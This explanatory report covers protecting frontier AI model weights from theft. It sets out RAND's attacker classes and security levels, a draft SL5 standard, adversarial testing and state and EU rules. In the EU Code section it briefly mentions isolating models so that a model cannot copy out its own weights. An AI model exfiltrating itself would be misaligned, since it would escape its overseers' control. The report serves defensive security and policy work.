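# Combining Required Security Controls with Adversarial Testing at AI Developers

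## What is being protected, and the two kinds of evidence that it is safe

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who loads them into suitable software can have the model answer questions, write code or do whatever else it learned to do. Companies that build the most advanced models mostly keep the weights secret. A company can offer two kinds of evidence that its weights are safe from theft. It can show that it has put a prescribed list of protective measures in place, or that skilled people tried to steal the weights with its permission and failed.

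### Why theft is final

A model's weights capture almost everything that went into making it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves avoid those costs but still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word). They also need the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

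Stealing weights means copying them. The original file is unaltered, so a capable attacker can take a copy without anyone noticing, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its account of RAND's work. The developer can't cancel the stolen copy as it could a stolen password, because the copy runs on the thieves' own machines, where no update or account ban can reach it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, noted that whoever holds the weights can also strip out the safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. RAND cites press reports of leaks at Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, and judges that at least one of them, perhaps both, put a model that then ranked among the best permanently beyond its developer's control. Even a single theft can't be reversed once it is detected, so evidence of safety has to be about prevention,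 and the developer has to gather it before anyone has stolen anything.

Two features of weights help the defender. First, they form a discrete file, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the research know-how behind a model is much harder to gather up, since it sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Second, the file for a frontier model runs to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer slower and easier to spot. However, a thief could reduce the amount of data to transfer. A model still performs decently with only 4 bits for each number, so a terabyte of weights stored at 16 bits per number can be compressed to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous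 capabilities. RAND advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the file on disk.

Developers rarely keep just one copy of a working model. They may have separate copies for training, research, internal use and serving customers, and sometimes one on another organisation's premises. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. Each copy contains the whole model, so an attacker needs to steal only the least protected one.

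### Who might try

Whether weights are safe depends on who attacks them. RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and head start behind a single operation. Each category includes the capabilities of the ones below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these definitions in 2026.

| Capacity | People and time | Budget, up to | Head start | A plain example |
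|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | None | A hobbyist who sends the same phishing email to every address he can find |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | A freelance hacker who tries the developer among other likely targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, legitimate access | A disgruntled researcher who copies the weights before resigning |
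| OC4 | A hundred people, including spies and specialists in physical entry, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on one of its routine operations |
| OC5 | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State access developed over decades | A leading cyber power that has made these weights one of its few top priorities |

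The categories mark points on a continuum. OC3 groups a criminal gang with a lone employee because defending against each costs about the same, but the necessary measures only partly overlap. Proof that the gang would fail is therefore poor evidence that the employee would.

The budgets also need careful reading, because a state that has already built its tools pays far less for one more operation than the full price of developing them. AI has also changed what a small budget can buy. Thiergart mentioned someone who had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel as early as May 2025. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do, but much less about OC4 and OC5, where most operations never become public.

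### Baselines and adversarial tests

A control is a specific protective measure, such as encrypted storage or approval by two people. A control baseline is a prescribed list of controls. The *control baseline* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as a predefined set of controls assembled for the protection needs of a particular group or organisation. Ross and Pillitteri set out three security baselines, one each for low-, moderate- and high-impact US federal systems, with guidance on tailoring them. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, apply the same idea to weights, with one level for each operational capacity.

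To check a baseline, an assessor reads policies, inspects settings, interviews staff and tries individual controls. Trying a control is a test in the ordinary sense, which NIST's *Test* entry describes as comparing actual with expected behaviour under specified conditions. It shows whether the control works as expected. An adversarial test is an authorised attempt to reach what the controls protect, either by defeating them or by going around them. It also differs from an automated scan, which lists known flaws. According to IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, a penetration tester finds out whether an attacker could chain those flaws together to reach something that matters.

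Four types of adversarial test bear on the theft of weights.

| Test | Who attacks | What they know | Where they start | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Security specialists, in-house or hired | Anything from nothing to the full design, by agreement | Outside the network, or at an agreed point within it | Exploiting a weakness in the systems that the agreement names |
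| Red-team exercise | A team that imitates one kind of adversary, usually without the defenders' knowledge | What that adversary could find out | Where that adversary would start | Reaching a set goal, such as a dummy file in place of the weights |
| Exfiltration test | Specialists or a program | Where the data sit and how the environment works | Inside the protected environment | Dummy data arriving outside |
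| Insider exercise | A tester in the position of an employee or contractor | What such a person knows | Ordinary, legitimate access | Reaching or removing data that the role does not permit |

Giving penetration testers the full design follows the standard method, which begins with an analysis based on full knowledge of the system, according to the NIST text reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page. A hired team has only weeks to learn what a determined attacker may have years to learn. Jisc's *Penetration testing*, guidance from the UK body that runs the network for universities, adds that testers with prior knowledge can go straight to particular systems instead of spending time working out what might be there.

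A red-team exercise also tests the people who run the systems. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes it as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. According to the NIST guidance on ATO Pathways, the attackers may telephone an employee, send a false email or read a password over someone's shoulder. Penetration testing, by contrast, may happen largely in a laboratory.

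An exfiltration test assumes that an attacker has already broken in and checks whether data can get out. In the automated version that RAND describes, a program inside the protected environment tries to replicate itself and to contact an address on the internet. In the manual version, specialists start at the server that holds the weights and look for unusual routes out. Many Secret and Top Secret government networks run the automated version. Their main control is isolation, and they have no intended connection to the internet, yet one expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. The expert's estimate does not come with a count of the networks it covers.

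The names of these tests overlap in practice. Jisc's grey-box penetration test, in which the team receives a user account and plays a disaffected member of staff, is an insider exercise under the definitions above. RAND's "advanced red-teaming" also includes giving the team employee credentials. Readers of a test report should therefore check what the attackers knew and where they started before drawing conclusions from its title.

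### What each can and cannot show

A baseline's strength is its breadth. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribed employees, and warns that extra effort against one category does not make up for a gap in another. A good baseline has an entry for each, including routine measures too dull to interest most hired testers, such as shredding printed papers and reporting lost laptops. It can also address attacks that testers could not lawfully carry out for real, such as extorting an employee, by requiring limits on what any one employee can hand over.

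A completed baseline is much weaker evidence that the controls work together, or even that each works as written. In 2023 Microsoft had a permission system in place but set it wrongly, and an access token with wider permissions than intended exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. RAND also recounts the breach of the password manager LastPass, in which intruders exploited an old flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, installed a program that recorded keystrokes, and used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material. A complete list of controls for the company's own servers could still have missed that route.

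Suppose a developer's policy requires two people to approve any decryption of the weights. The software enforces the rule, and the assessor sees a log of paired approvals. But some years earlier, an administrator gave one member of the legal department access to all the encryption keys in case of an emergency, and nobody recorded it. An attacker who tricks that person out of a password can decrypt the weights without a second person's approval. This example is invented, but experts told RAND that such "break glass" privileges exist even in systems with several layers of defence, sometimes in departments with little technical experience.

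A red team might well have found the lawyer. Adversarial tests show what happens when someone attacks the whole system at once, including its forgotten exceptions. If the team gets the dummy file out, that proves a route exists. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because it covers only the routes the team tried in the time it had. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *CHECK penetration testing* compares a penetration test to a health check for things like high blood pressure or cholesterol. A penetration test also has the same limit as a health check, which gives no information about organs the doctor did not examine.

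Suppose a strong team spends six weeks attacking the servers that answer customers' requests and fails to break in. Its report is accurate, but a second copy of the weights, a snapshot that someone saved during training and forgot, sits on a research server outside the agreed scope. A thief who finds that copy can steal the weights without getting past anything the team tested. Uber lost user data in a similar way when attackers got into database backups in a less secure environment than the main system. A baseline helps if it requires the developer to search for every copy. If the assessor checks only the copies on the developer's own list, both kinds of evidence miss the forgotten snapshot, and having both is no better than having either one.

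Tests also can't imitate the most capable attackers. A developer could plausibly hire ten professionals for several months, which roughly matches the outside attackers in OC3, but it cannot hire a thousand people for several years with access that a state has built up over decades. Most testers also won't have a stock of unknown software flaws, while RAND expects the best-resourced states to have many. An earlier RAND study put the median time before an outsider discovers such a flaw at five years. Much of the case for OC5 therefore has to rest on reasoning about how the controls would hold up, supported by tests of particular parts.

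The two kinds of evidence overlap, because baselines often list tests among their controls. For example, the ATO Pathways text on red-team exercises is an entry in NIST's catalogue of controls. A tick beside that entry shows only that an exercise took place, and the attackers may have succeeded completely.

A developer with a full baseline and a set of test results still has to decide how much weight to give each, especially when they disagree. A tester might extract the dummy file even though every control is in place, or testers might find no way to extract it even though several controls are missing. Someone also has to judge whether the evidence as a whole shows adequate protection, and the developer, which knows the system best, has the most to gain from a favourable answer. RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share, but it wants policymakers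 to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, could give only a personal estimate that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, because none of this information was public. To give outsiders better evidence, a developer has to disclose more about its protection without helping attackers find weaknesses.

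## How RAND's security levels pair controls with tests

RAND defines each of its five security levels by the class of attacker that a system can likely stop. An SL3 system, for example, can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, the attackers in the OC3 class. Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that RAND estimates a system would need to reach it. The benchmarks include both controls and adversarial tests, and the tests become more demanding as the attackers become more capable.

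### Where the benchmarks come from

A developer could adopt every measure in the SL3 benchmark and still lose its weights to a criminal gang, or it could keep the gang out by other means. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions, not override them. The benchmarks can help distinguish an organisation that consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level from one that reaches the same goals in a slightly different way.

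RAND chose concrete lists of requirements because two AI developers could otherwise reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker, and people outside the company would bear part of the harm if one of them were wrong. General frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements, which suits a company that mostly bears its own losses. RAND accepts that a list can distract an organisation from its own needs.

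The lists rest mainly on interviews. The methodology chapter lists 32 experts: eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who used to work at such organisations, six government security specialists, six from the wider security industry and two specialists in insider threats. (The concluding chapter gives the total as 31, but the breakdown adds up to 32.) Fourteen of the 32 worked for the kind of company that would have to pay for the measures, and they also knew best what those companies could put into practice.

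RAND asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 ways of getting at weights. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 meant more than 80 percent. RAND then added defences against each attack to the benchmark at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, an adversary can invest in a company and later use that position to press for access. This attack scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so investor vetting first appears at SL4.

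The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND used judgement to combine their numbers, ranges and remarks. An attack with a score of 1 can still matter, because the score describes a single operation. Five independent attempts with a 20 percent chance each would have about a two-thirds chance of at least one success. "Success" here means getting closer to the weights, and other defences may remain. RAND then revised the lists over several rounds of consultation to account for how measures interact and the need for backups when one fails.

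### How the tests grow

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main tests added | Existing requirements to match | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Yearly search for flaws by the developer's own staff | None of the four named at higher levels | No number set |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists (OC2) | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation | None of the four named at higher levels | No number set |
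| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Continuous penetration testing; elite outside red team with design documents, code and employee credentials | NIST SP 800-171, and later CMMC 2.0 Level 3 | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Automated and manual exfiltration tests; red-teaming of the weights' physical protection; testers who have dealt with foreign intelligence services | FedRAMP High | Four |
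| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Standing search for unknown flaws | Protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI | Eight |

At SL1, the developer's own security team, which may be one person, looks for vulnerabilities at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited third party must review and penetration test the system before anyone considers it secure, so a developer with every SL2 control but no outside test has not met the benchmark. Developers also run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and send their own staff fake phishing messages to find out who needs training.

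Most SL2 controls are good industry practice applied everywhere. The weights stay on servers, a key management system holds the encryption keys, and staff log in with hardware security keys. Researchers may make copies that nobody tracks individually, provided the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches the network for them. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it ranks them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A clean SL2 test report is therefore no evidence that the developer could stop a hostile employee.

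Testing changes most at SL3, because RAND assumes the attacker may be an insider, know of an unpublished software flaw, or have spent longer studying the system than the people who built it. The developer's security team runs penetration tests continuously, and SL3 also calls for testing whether intruders can get into the buildings. An outside red team receives the design documents, source code, employee credentials and enough money for complicated attacks. It can ask for any further access it needs to test other parts of the system. RAND expects the team to include people with a record of finding and exploiting flaws, for instance from Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown vulnerabilities.

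The controls at SL3 need testers who have the code and a researcher's credentials. Even authorised staff may not read the weights directly, and one approved way for them to work is through interfaces that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. RAND gives two examples of interfaces that would fail. One returns a single weight when the user gives its position, so a user could run it repeatedly until they had every weight. The other lets a researcher run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores its output) and see the score, which an engineer could also use to work out the weights. An assessor with a checklist might record that the security team had approved an interface, while a tester with the code and credentials could try to extract the weights through it.

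At SL4, the red team needs a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Its targets include the guarded rooms and machines that hold the weights. The developer runs automated and manual exfiltration tests inside that protected setup. Its security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of state-level operations. The developer also occasionally tests employees' integrity.

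SL4 controls also make the testing more manageable. Developers remove functions and connections until experts can review, monitor and attack every remaining security-critical part, often by hand. For example, all traffic between the protected setup and the outside world passes through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, so testers have far fewer possibilities to examine than on a general-purpose server. But these restrictions take away many of the tools and shortcuts researchers are used to, which makes their work slower and less convenient.

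For testing, SL5 adds a permanent group of top specialists who search for unknown flaws that might affect the system, rather than a larger red team. Their work does not imitate an OC5 operation, and RAND words the level with corresponding caution. It defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system "can likely thwart", but SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a more direct way to test against OC5 attackers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for quarterly exercises led by the US National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA. Their teams would use unknown software flaws, physical intrusion, social engineering and insider credentials, and developers would have to fix critical findings quickly. Government teams would come closer to an OC5 attacker than commercial testers, who cannot reproduce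 some of the techniques he proposes, but a quarterly exercise would still be much shorter than an operation that runs for years.

### Borrowed requirements without the certificates

From SL3 upwards, RAND also refers developers to requirements that the US government already uses. NIST SP 800-171 applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. The third and highest level of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) protects the same kind of information from persistent, well-resourced attackers, but the Department of Defense was still working out that level's requirements when RAND published in 2024. FedRAMP is the federal programme for assessing and authorising cloud services, and its "High" controls are for high-impact systems. Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI) covers some of the government's most closely guarded secrets.

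RAND asks developers to put the measures in place but not to obtain the certificates. An SL4 developer needs controls equivalent to FedRAMP High but not necessarily FedRAMP certification. An SL5 developer needs protection equivalent to TS/SCI but no government accreditation. RAND likewise refers to the measures in CMMC Level 3 but not its assessment process. At SL2, RAND does ask that the outside testers be accredited.

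A company can therefore start work without waiting for a government process designed for other organizations. Without a certificate, however, outsiders have only the developer's word that it matches FedRAMP High, unless another assessor checks. The borrowed requirements protect government documents and cloud services, so a developer could satisfy them while running an interface that leaks model weights one at a time. RAND's own lists add measures specific to AI, some of which RAND considers less reliable than the rest because the field is so new.

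### Independent layers

The benchmarks call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Testers examine each layer separately, and RAND treats the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system's security.

Suppose a developer claims two layers of security: encryption that makes the weights unreadable outside approved hardware, and a network boundary that stops large transfers. To test the boundary, the developer places an unencrypted dummy file inside the protected environment and lets the testers start from there. If they get the file out, the system has failed, even though a real thief would also have had to break the encryption. The boundary has to work on its own because it is meant to protect the weights if someone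 finds a flaw in the encryption.

Under this rule, a test report that the testers did not reach the weights does not show that the system passed RAND's test. They may have broken one layer, which is enough to fail, before another layer stopped them.

The number of layers rises with the security level because stronger attackers can exploit more flaws that defenders don't know about. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, two layers would both fail once in a hundred attacks, four once in ten thousand and eight once in a hundred million. These figures are only an illustration, and real failures are often related. If one administrator's account controls both the encryption keys and the network boundary, a thief who steals that password defeats both, so the two controls amount to one layer. RAND does not prescribe what the layers should be, so an assessor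 has to check for shared accounts, software and suppliers before accepting the developer's count.

Testing layers separately also helps because hired testers lack a state's stock of unknown flaws. The developer can grant them the access such a flaw would give an attacker, such as full control of a server, and see whether the next layer holds. The testers still need the skill to attack that layer as a state would.

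### What the experts could not agree on

RAND's experts largely agreed about the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter or looser, and some would have added or removed a few measures. They disagreed about what could work at all for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every class of attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

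If the optimists are right, the extra measures at SL4 and SL5 cost a great deal and add little, but if the pessimists are right, no list of controls or test result could support a claim to have reached SL5. Ordinary testing cannot settle the disagreement, because a hired team's failure to break into an SL4 system is what the optimists would expect, and the pessimists can reply that the team was not an OC5 attacker.

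Much of the disagreement among experts concerned measures that would slow research. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure without a sharp cut in the number of people authorised to access them, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Experts also disagreed about capping the rate at which data can leave systems with access to the weights. RAND's answer to the first dispute is to harden the interfaces, so that more people can work with a model without being able to copy it. Its SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, but only 20 to make copies.

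The experts agreed more readily on which measures belonged in each benchmark than on which contributed most to security. This makes a partly completed benchmark hard to interpret, because an assessor can't look up how much protection the missing measures would have provided. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that sound, modern security infrastructure is important and that confidential computing is promising. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the hardware, but RAND did not consider it ready for production use with AI chips in mid-2024.

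### A draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would likely require help from the national security community. Thiergart similarly argued in 2025 that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to build a solution together. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the U.S. government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

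The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, brings together staff from AI developers, data centre operators, chip providers and government. It aims for US developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so (SL5 Task Force, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting security features into chips, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029.

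The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls behind the US federal baselines. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay keeps NIST's wording, fills some of the blanks and adds guidance. For instance, one control requires an organisation to enforce its own policies on the flow of information. The overlay adds a policy that all data from outside must wait in an isolated staging area until it passes screening for hostile content, such as poisoned training data. Developers that already use the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

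The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, recommends the same method in *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which is to start from NIST's high-impact baseline and record where AI hardware needs additional controls. NIST has begun to examine those differences in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft study published in July that covers threats to purpose-built AI infrastructure and gaps in its security.

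The Task Force's draft covers 43 controls and turns some of RAND's general requirements into a specific design. It keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones within a network that has no outside connection. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run with direct access to the weights, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, which might prevent developers from training one model across distant data centres. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link between facilities, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic. The draft covers both theft and sabotage, and protects research and software as well as weights.

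RAND thought an SL5 developer might still serve the public from specially built, tamper-proof devices, though it knew of none that existed. But the Task Force's network contains no publicly accessible systems. It is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which could gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it.

Most of the checks in the draft concern components. Before accepting AI chips, a developer tests a sample to confirm that the chips prevent the host computer from reading their protected memory, can prove their identity and configuration, and reject unsigned firmware. Inspectors examine critical hardware for tampering, using methods such as X-rays. These checks cover only the components, but they matter because a developer cannot easily fix a chip's design after delivery.

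Thiergart and colleagues require exfiltration tests of the running system but let each developer decide how often to hold them. None of the 43 controls comes from the catalogue's assessment family, which contains penetration testing and red-team exercises, probably because the draft covers only measures with long lead times. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which incorporates FedRAMP High. A developer that followed only the current draft would do less adversarial testing than RAND asks for at SL3.

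The draft also has the developer approve its own buildings. It borrows the physical requirements for US intelligence facilities but replaces the government accreditor with the company's chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this kind of self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

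## What laws, codes and company commitments require

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to publish their own security plans and follow them. Neither law requires a developer to adopt a particular control, reach one of RAND's levels or let anyone try to steal its weights. The European Union's code of practice pairs listed controls with adversarial tests, much as RAND does, but companies choose whether to sign it. Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government a larger role, and none has become law. Six large companies have signed an accord with the White House, but it has no legal force.

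| Instrument | Controls | Tests or audits | Who sees the results | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer chooses and describes its own | None required | The public sees the plan and summaries of risk assessments; the state receives summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer chooses its own and describes them "in detail" | None required | As in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
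| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | A list, with equivalents allowed | External reviews, red-teaming, bug bounties, integrity tests of staff | The EU's AI Office; summaries for the public where needed | Fines if the developer has broken the underlying AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026, since revised | Federal minimum requirements for developers' plans | Yearly compliance audit; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers by methods they propose | Verifiers report to the Commerce Department | Verifiers prescribe corrective action |
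| MONITOR Act, a bill | Approval needed before release | Independent organisations evaluate models | The regulator | No release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government safety standards for models | Government evaluators test models inside the company | The government | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| White House accord, voluntary | The companies' own minimum standards | An outside auditor checks the controls | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |

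### California makes developers keep their own promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The act, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer with a very capable model but little revenue could fall below that threshold, even though its weights would be just as useful to a thief.

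SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. Another is its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law does not name any of those standards, and it lets the developer decide how much outside assessment to use and what kind. A third party could therefore test only whether the model refuses to help with biological weapons, without examining the security of the servers that hold the weights.

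SB 53 gets most of its force from requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a large developer doesn't, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about doing so. (Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.) Suppose one developer promises in its framework to have an outside firm run a red-team exercise every year, and another promises "appropriate security testing". If neither holds an exercise this year, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. Developers' lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

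A developer can also weaken a promise in its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Readers could still compare the two versions and see that a promised yearly exercise had been removed.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose little about their security. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from how a developer stores a model, so these assessments could cover theft.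 But a developer does not have to hand over a penetration test report or say whether it has one, and it can redact what it publishes to protect its cybersecurity.

The law does not define "unreleased", which creates some uncertainty. A company that sells online access to a model has released the model in one sense but kept the weights to itself. The sensible reading is that such weights are still unreleased, since a thief would gain a copy of something the public does not have. A federal bill avoids this ambiguity by using "nonpublic" instead.

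### A theft that nobody has to report

Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to or removal of a frontier model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose a developer finds in March that an intruder copied the weights of its newest model in January, and it knows of no injury. On a plain reading, it has nothing to report. A 24-hour deadline covers incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they already qualify as critical safety incidents. The injury might come years later, when investigators might struggle to connect it to the theft. Since nobody can get a stolen copy back, an early report would mainly help to warn other developers who use similar defences and to prepare the authorities, and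 the injury condition delays both.

An employee might report the theft anyway. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes weight thefts that cause damage to property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. A security engineer with that responsibility can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to forbid the disclosure.

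A California Assembly committee analysis describes draft amendments to SB 53 that would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would not have begun until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out. Because the audits would have covered only compliance, an auditor would have had no grounds to object to a weak protocol that the developer followed.

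### New York removed its audit

New York began with stricter rules than California's and then moved closer to them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The original required a yearly independent compliance audit with a redacted public report, and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed both provisions, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

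New York's clause on weights is nearly identical to California's, but the sentence introducing it differs. The bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. The words "in detail" should make it easier for New York to object to a framework that mentions encryption and access limits but does not explain either.

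New York also gives a regulator more discretion. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could plausibly require developers to state whether an outside team attacked their systems in the past year and when the next attempt is due. It would have a much weaker basis for requiring such an attack, because the additional requirements mentioned in the law cover only reporting and publication.

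Developers must report incidents to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so a developer that discovers in March that a theft occurred in January still has no duty to report it. The amendments also removed the original act's protections for employees who raise safety concerns, which Cooley notes as a departure from California. Employees in New York would have to look for protection in other laws.

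Other states may follow California's model. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint when he signed it. *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that the Illinois legislature passed a similar transparency bill, SB 315, in 2026.

### The European code lists both controls and tests

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the physical infrastructure they run on with an adequate level of cybersecurity. The Act does not define "adequate," but the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and those that don't must show this another way.

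Under the chapter, each signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. This resembles RAND's method of defining a level by its attackers, except that the company picks the level. The minimum is close to the OC3 class, and the goal must cover state attackers only if the company expects them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download, since stealing it would give a thief nothing new.

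An appendix lists the controls. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, which could reveal forgotten copies. They encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use. They restrict entry to data centres and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices. Their security teams review and harden the interfaces through which staff and software reach the weights, for example by limiting the rate of output. Signatories also check the backgrounds of people who have or might obtain access, and run models in isolated environments so that a model cannot copy its own weights out.

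A signatory can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. RAND's benchmarks are similarly flexible, and in both cases the drawback is that someone has to judge whether the replacement is as good.

The Code also calls for evidence that the controls work. Signatories are to use independent external security reviews, frequent red-teaming of their networks and physical access, bug bounties for public-facing systems, and integrity tests of their personnel. The integrity tests matter because background checks cover only what a person did before joining. These measures come closer to RAND's SL3 benchmark than anything in either state law. But the Code does not define "frequent", specify the red team's skill, budget and access, or set a pass mark. A company could record either a two-week exercise by a junior team or a three-month attempt by specialists with employee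 credentials as red-teaming.

Signatories send their safety frameworks and reports on individual models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publish summaries where necessary. They also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. This requirement applies even if no one is injured, so the developer that discovers January's theft in March would have to report it in Europe but not in California.

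Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, 3 percent is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

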